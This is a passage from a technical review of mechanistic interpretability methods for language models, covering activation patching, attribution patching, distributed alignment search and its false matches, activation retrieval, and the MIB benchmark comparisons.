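The penalty adds half the squared distance between the two vectors to a term that gets smaller as their directions become more similar. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted output. In experiments with synthetic data, a version applied only to the directions under study also worked better when the researchers transferred the alignment to new classes.

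Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways are gone, and they have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. The penalty also assumes that the researcher's hypothesis is correct, because the hypothesis determines which natural activations are averaged.

### When the model compensates

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, as it did when backup heads took over from the name movers in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues report that McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of behaviour in large language models, where ablating one component activated later ones that are ordinarily inactive. Researchers often call this self-repair.

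Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0 (the figures are invented). Removing the head should reduce the difference to 1.0. But if a later head compensates by adding 1.7, the researcher measures 2.7 and may conclude that the removed head contributed only 0.3. That figure correctly predicts the effect of deleting the head, but it understates the head's contribution in an ordinary run, where it supplies most of the difference.

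### The choice of metric and corruption

The choice of metric can affect which heads seem to matter. Wu, Geiger and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small separately for the position of the repeated name. When they counted changed answers, every head scored 0%. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had included in their circuit, together scored less than 20%, compared with about 48% for the combined output of all the layer's heads. Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads.

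Wang and colleagues measured changes in logit difference and described a few specialised heads. The two accounts overlap, because leaving out heads 6 and 10 did more damage than leaving out any others. Counting changed answers misses partial effects, so someone who used only that metric might have ruled out every head in the layer.

The type of corruption matters too. Some researchers corrupt a run by adding random noise, which is more likely than swapping "Mary" and "John" to produce activations that no text would, because the swap leaves an ordinary sentence. Grant and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Nanda that explored the problem indirectly, through attention patterns in runs corrupted with noise.

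### Can any network match any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search rotates activations before swapping parts of them, which assumes that concepts lie along directions. If some concepts have nonlinear representations, it seems natural to allow more flexible transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the transformation, except that it must be reversible, we can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

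- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinitely long. This holds for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- Every layer has at least one activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, although they concede that the third may not hold in theory. The second, that every input leaves a unique activation, explains much of the result. If it holds, a flexible enough transformation can identify the inputs behind a swap, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that produces that answer. The transformation, not the network, then implements the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed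 a similar problem with probes, which can learn a task themselves.

Experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear transformations, 100% of swaps gave the predicted output in Pythia models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which had failed to learn the task, though the match was worse than before training.

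Ordinary held-out tests are not enough to exclude the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues measured accuracy on examples held out from training, and the untrained models still passed. Their proof, however, shows only that a suitable transformation exists. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee that anyone could learn the transformation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They also failed to match one algorithm, which copies its first input, to a small network, and they blame the limited capacity of their transformation.

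It may be better to ask how complex the transformation has to be. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear transformation gave a nearly perfect match from the start of training to the end. Linear transformations came close only once the model was fully trained. So a match with a simple transformation reflects something the model has learned, but a match with a complex one may not.

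Researchers could also allow only linear transformations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, as it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But this rule might miss some real representations, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence of nonlinear ones in neural networks more generally. They also see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

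### Linear transformations can mislead too

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. If it were true, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but they found a linear transformation that made swapping "gender" change whether the verb was singular or plural.

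Suppose the activation is (g, n), where g is −1 when the subject is "man" and 1 when it is "woman", and the model uses a plural verb if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each.

1. Transform (g, n) into (g, n − 2g). The activation for "man", (−1, −1), becomes (−1, 1).
2. Replace the first number with the one for "woman", which gives (1, 1).
3. Reverse the transformation. The second number becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the activation is (1, 3).

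The model now writes "are". The transformation has connected gender with the number of the verb, although nothing in the model does so. An ordinary rotation cannot amplify a difference like this. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions, which worked much more consistently than rotation alone. They also prove that rotations can produce such false matches, but only under stricter conditions.

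They regard the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case. In the general case, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. Models use gender to choose pronouns and number to choose verb forms, so both directions can have real but unrelated functions.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis than the rule about gender. To add 27 and 64, a model might first record that it must carry a one because 7 + 4 exceeds 9. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B where swapping this "carry" value could change the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions.

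They note that this is strong evidence but not proof, because models can compensate for ablated components, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found. They therefore moved activations within the two dimensions and recorded the output at each point. For real subject–verb agreement, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the supposed "carry" value, all the natural activations lay in a region where the answer did not change. The difference between sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

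*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under interventions, we can't infer from this where the network represents each variable.

### Controls, and a use for retrieval

Different problems call for different checks:

| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The patch opens a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, then repeat the search with random weights in that component | The whole component has no effect, or random weights work as well |
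| The patched activation is unnatural | Compare it with natural activations and test it in other contexts | It lies unusually far from them, or its effect changes with context |
| Other components compensate | Hold them at their original values, or remove them as well | A component that seemed idle now has a large effect |
| The metric or corruption determines the result | Use logit differences, changed answers and several kinds of corrupted prompt | Different components stand out each time |
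| A successful edit suggests where a fact is stored | Edit other layers too | The edit works equally well there |
| The transformation does the work | Try an untrained model and an absurd algorithm | The match is just as good |

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it. This makes it harder for a patch to create a pathway that bypasses the normal one. Searching there does not prevent the false matches that Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe, because they found those matches in the residual stream.

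Retrieval can help check whether a patched activation is unnatural. A researcher could search a store of activations from the same layer for the patched activation's nearest neighbour, then compare the distance between them with the usual distance between a natural activation and its nearest neighbour. In the first example of this section, if the store contained only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the nearest stored activation to (0, 1) would be 1.41 away. The search should use distance instead of HARP's dot products, because a stored activation can have a large dot product with the target and still be far from it.

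In a space with thousands of dimensions, an unusual value along one direction may barely change an activation's distance from its nearest neighbours. Suppose natural activations are typically 10 units from their nearest neighbours, and a patch moves one of them 2 units in a direction along which natural activations never vary. The distance rises only to √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2. It would be better to compare activations only along the directions that the patch changes, as Grant and colleagues do in the second version of their penalty.

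Distance alone may not expose a false match of the kind that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found, because the patched activation can be close to activations that the model produces for other inputs. The texts saved with those neighbours might expose it. If a patch meant to change only gender moves the activation close to those from sentences with plural subjects, the researcher can see that it has also changed grammatical number. The store must contain enough text like the test prompts, though, or even their unpatched activations will look unusual. The researcher should therefore run the same search on the unpatched activations first.

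## What each method costs and how they can be combined

Researchers who use a store of activations to check their patches need compute for both methods. Building the store takes a lot of compute, but searching it takes little. Patching needs little more than a pair of prompts, but the compute it takes grows with every component, position and prompt pair they test.

### Costs on one model

Gemma-2-9B, the model behind HARP's results, has 42 layers of 16 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 50-token prompt takes 42 × 16 × 50 = 33,600 runs of the model for a single pair of prompts. Patching the whole residual stream takes 42 × 50 = 2,100 runs but doesn't separate the effects of individual heads. Patching single neurons takes far more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla,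 a model with 70 billion parameters.

HARP's index holds 26 million activations from one layer. At two bytes per number, the vectors alone take 26 million × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 186 GB, which fits on one solid-state drive. Indexing all 42 layers would take about 7.8 TB. Building the one-layer index requires running the model on 26 million tokens. The 33,600 patched runs for one pair of prompts process about 1.7 million tokens, so by this rough measure, building the index takes as much computation as patching every head for 15 pairs.

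After that, a search needs one run of the model to get the target activation, plus the agent's work. Balasubramanian and Feizi allowed their agent up to 25 steps for discovering concepts, five for building a detector and one for guessing a secret word. They acknowledge that each query takes more work than it would with an already trained SAE or oracle.

Reading attention takes one run of the model, which produces a grid of weights for each of the 672 heads. With 50 tokens, each grid has 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 weights, because a head can't attend to later positions. That makes 856,800 weights in all, so most of the work is deciding which to look at.

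The methods also differ in how much someone has to know before starting:

| Method | Needed beforehand | What the researcher computes | Result | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation retrieval | A large, varied store of activations | Similarity to stored activations | Texts that suggest a concept | A concept the model represents but doesn't use | A relation between tokens, or a topic missing from the store |
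| Reading attention | A pattern to look for, or a way to group patterns | All heads' weights, in one run | The positions each head draws on | A large weight on a token that contributes little | Information that came through another token |
| Activation patching | Paired prompts and a metric | One run per component and position | Each component's effect on the output | A patch that opens a dormant pathway | A component that others compensate for |
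| Attribution patching | Paired prompts and a metric | Two forward passes and one backward pass | An estimate of every component's effect | An overestimate, which exact patching can catch | An effect that a gradient misses |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm and its predictions for paired prompts | A trained rotation | Directions that can be swapped | A match created by the training | A variable with no linear representation |

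### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi used on one of their robot models, replaces thousands of patched runs with an estimate. It relies on gradients. The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation is a list of numbers, one for each number in the activation, that gives how fast the metric would change if that number increased slightly. To estimate the effect of copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, we multiply the change in each number by its gradient and add up the results:

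estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · gradient in the clean run

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clean activation is (2, 1, 3), the corrupted one is (1, 1, 5) and the gradient is (0.5, −2, −0.3). The corrupted activation minus the clean one is (−1, 0, 2). Its dot product with the gradient is −0.5 + 0 − 0.6 = −1.1, so patching this activation should lower the metric by about 1.1. The second number has the steepest gradient but doesn't affect the estimate, because it is the same in both runs.

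This method needs far fewer runs because a single backward pass from the metric produces the gradients for every activation in the model, just as it does in training. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and each patch then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the total for Gemma-2-9B is equivalent to four runs instead of 33,600.

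### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

One error in the gradient estimate arises when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between "apple" and "pear", and the score for "apple" is 6 higher than the score for "pear" in the clean run and 6 lower in the corrupted run. The weight on "apple" falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But in the clean run the weight is so near its maximum that a small change in the score hardly affects it. The gradient there is 0.0025, so multiplying by the score change of −12 gives an estimated fall of only 0.03.

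The other arises when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a head raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, its total effect is 0.2. If an estimate overstates the reduction by 10%, giving 1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' corrected method, AtP*, handles each problem separately. For attention, it calculates the patched weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Blocking the later layer in the example would leave the direct effect of 2.0, so the head would no longer appear to have no effect. In Gemma-2-9B, the correction for cancellation adds 42 backward passes, or about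 half that if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

Integrated gradients offer a more general correction by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values, rather than using the gradient at one end. In the attention example, the gradients at score differences of 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8 average 0.084. Multiplying this average by −12 gives an estimated fall of 1.00, close to the true 0.995.

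In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested two versions with five steps each. One moves the model's input vectors gradually from one prompt to the other, and the number of passes it needs grows with the number of steps. The other moves the activations one layer at a time, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers. For Gemma-2-9B, the first would need on the order of five passes and the second on the order of 210.

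Kramár and colleagues recommend using all such estimates as a filter. The researcher ranks the components by estimated effect and patches the top ones exactly, which exposes any overestimates. Missed components are a bigger problem because the researcher doesn't patch them. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate how large an effect could still be hidden among them.

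On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative tested, and AtP* did better still. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts. It is less certain to work as well for whole layers, where the changes are larger and a gradient-based estimate is more likely to be wrong. The tests also used exact patching as the standard, so they treat a component as idle if exact patching misses its effect because other components compensate for it.

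### Ranking methods for finding circuits

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark because researchers had been testing each new method with tasks and metrics they chose themselves. The benchmark fixes the models, the prompts and the corrupted version of each prompt. It also keeps one set of test prompts private.

One half of the benchmark is about circuits. The tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, sums with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Each method scores the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, gives all the others the values they have on the corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer is left:

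f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is a difference in logits, and f is 1 if the circuit behaves like the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection replaced. Because a method could do well simply by keeping many connections, Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The first, in the table, is the area between f and 1, which is 0 for a perfect match. The second is the area under f, which is larger when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. This area can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may favour that answer more than the full model does.

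They also trained a model to follow a known circuit for the names task, so they could check directly how well each method's scores separate the circuit's connections from the rest (measured by AUROC, where higher is better).

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
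| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| The same, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between components | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Integrating over inputs did best on average across the models and tasks. Exact patching did worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5, and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together. A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from estimates on many prompts than from exact effects on a few.

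The similarity method is the closest in the benchmark to activation retrieval. It keeps a connection if the output of one component resembles the input of another, and it never intervenes. It usually beat random scores but not attribution patching, and on the names task it did worse than random in the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.74). It tied with integration over inputs on the known circuit, the only test scored without patching. The other scores come from patching with the same corrupted prompts that the causal methods used to choose connections, which gives those methods an advantage. One small model with a built-in circuit is too little evidence to determine how large that advantage is.

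### Ranking methods for locating a variable

The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. Each method selects part of an activation, and its score is the percentage of swaps that change the model's answer as an algorithm predicts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B on three variables: the position of the right option in a question about colours, the country a city belongs to, and whether to carry a one in addition. Each figure is the average score over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last two rows come from a later competition.

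| What the researcher swaps | Position of option | Country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Selected single numbers | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| The same, trained with a simple nonlinear step | not entered | 70 (79) | 53 (65) |
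| The same, trained with a small neural network | 81 (94) | 70 (78) | not entered |

Distributed alignment search beat the other original methods, as expected, because it is the only one that learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions. SAE features did no better than the activation's raw numbers. Even swapping the whole activation gives the right result in about half the country tests, because half of them should leave the answer unchanged. For example, moving the country from one prompt to another shouldn't affect a question about a city's language.

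No method produced convincing evidence for the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. The first suggestion fits the later finding by Sutter, Yao and colleagues that an apparent "carry" direction in the same Llama model was an artefact.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the benchmark that November. To find circuits, one team averaged the scores of several methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative when they resampled the data. Averaging generally scored better on the area under f, and discarding unstable connections did especially well on closeness to the full model, but neither approach was reliably better. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the second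 team's distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integration over inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. They did not compare running times, so the results don't show which method works best for a given amount of computing.

To locate variables, one team added nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search. This raised the average for countries from 58% to 70% but did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that aren't in the model, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues had proved. The simple nonlinear step did about as well as the small network, which is mildly reassuring, but without a control such as an untrained model, neither result rules out the problem.

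None of the methods in the main comparisons searches stored activations, so the benchmark doesn't rank retrieval against patching. The two would be hard to rank anyway, because researchers use retrieval to find candidate concepts and patching to test them.

### One prompt, three methods

The methods have different requirements and fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use those that need little compute to decide where to apply those that need more. The earlier prompt about the boxes, "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. Box A contains the", has 18 tokens, so patching every head of Gemma-2-9B at every position would take 672 × 18 = 12,096 runs. The results in the following procedure are invented.

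1. Run the model, take the activation at the last token in a late layer, and search the store. The nearest texts are about to name an apple or another fruit. This suggests that the model is about to write "apple" and may also represent "fruit".
2. Read the attention weights at the last token from the same run. Multiply each weight by the length of the value vector, and list the heads that take most from "apple". There are nine.
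3. Write the corrupted prompt, with the fruits swapped, and use attribution patching to estimate the effect of every head at every position. Six of the nine heads score highly. So do 14 others, some of which act at the label "A" and may carry information along a less direct route.
4. Patch all 23 candidates exactly. Then patch those that have an effect together, in case some of them back each other up.
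5. Repeat with new fruits, other labels and the boxes in a different order.

Exact patching of the single heads in the fourth step takes 23 runs instead of 12,096. If the patches confirm the effect of the heads that attend to "apple", we can say that the model's choice of fruit depends on information copied from that word. We would need the hammer test described earlier to find out whether the choice also depends on "fruit".

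Attribution patching can also make up for a weakness in the second step. Someone who had only read attention patterns would have kept the three heads that turned out to do little and missed the 14 that don't attend to "apple". Retrieval doesn't help here with finding the swap that makes the experiment work, so a person has to realise that the pairing of fruits and boxes matters.

A researcher who already knows that a change in the prompt alters the answer can also start with patching. Attribution patching can find a place where the difference between the two runs affects the answer. Subtracting one run's activation there from the other's removes what the two prompts have in common, and the researcher can then search the store with the difference. The nearest neighbours may share a misleading theme, as in HARP's later searches, so the researcher should test the label with a further patch along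 the proposed concept direction.

### Choosing heads by similarity, then scaling them

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, combined similarity and intervention on real models. They started with a concept vector, which could be an SAE feature or a difference of averages. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and what each attention head adds to the residual stream on texts that contain the concept. They then averaged each head's similarity over the texts and kept the heads with the highest averages. The measurement takes one forward pass per text. To intervene, they multiplied the output of those heads by a single number while the model generated text.

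Su and colleagues used roughly 100 texts to select five of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, all in the later layers, for the concept "French". The unmodified model answered 85.35% of 3,188 French questions in French. Multiplying the five heads' output by −1 reduced the share to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself reduced it to 3.98% at best, and only after they had searched for a suitable strength.

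In Su and colleagues' study, heads chosen by similarity do affect the output, although Opiełka and colleagues found no overlap between the top five heads chosen by similarity and by patching. The two studies measured similarity differently. Opiełka and colleagues compared a head's outputs with one another, whereas Su and colleagues compared them with a given concept vector. The language of an answer is a property of the words the model is about to produce, so heads that write "French" late in the network are well placed to influence it. Choosing heads by their similarity to a concept vector would be more likely to miss a head that only affects where a later head attends.

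Multiplying by −1 is also a stronger change than removing the heads, because it makes them reduce the likelihood of French instead of contributing nothing. The experiment shows that the heads can control the language, but not how much the model normally depends on them. Multiplying by 0 would test that more directly.

The results for "San Francisco" were less tidy. Reversing the chosen heads made the model list New York City and London among five cities in California, so the effect wasn't limited to the name "San Francisco". Su and colleagues suspect that the SAE feature was too broad. When they amplified the heads by a factor of 10,000, the model kept repeating "San Francisco". An intervention that large raises the doubts about unnatural activations discussed in the previous section.

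### Agents with causal tools

A person chose the concepts in that study, whereas HARP's agent proposes its own. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not compare HARP with a version that could also patch activations or read attention, so their results don't show how much those tools would add. They cite other agents, including SAGE (2026), which tests explanations of SAE features, and agents that use interpretability tools to look for hidden objectives in a model. These agents have different tasks, so their results wouldn't show this either.

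Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such a comparison. An agent that took 25 steps and ran attribution patching at each one would use the equivalent of about 100 forward passes. Exact checks on the top 20 components at each step would add another 500.

Keeping the comparison fair would be harder. HARP's agent never receives the text behind its target activation, but patching and attention patterns both require running the model on that text. If the agent could read the prompt, it might do better only because it could see the answer. The tools would have to run the prompt without showing it to the agent, and return only effects and numbered positions. The agent without causal tools would need the same number of steps and the same access to activations. The agent with causal tools would also need a separate set of prompts to test its final claims, because an agent that tries hundreds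 of patches will find some that seem to work by chance.
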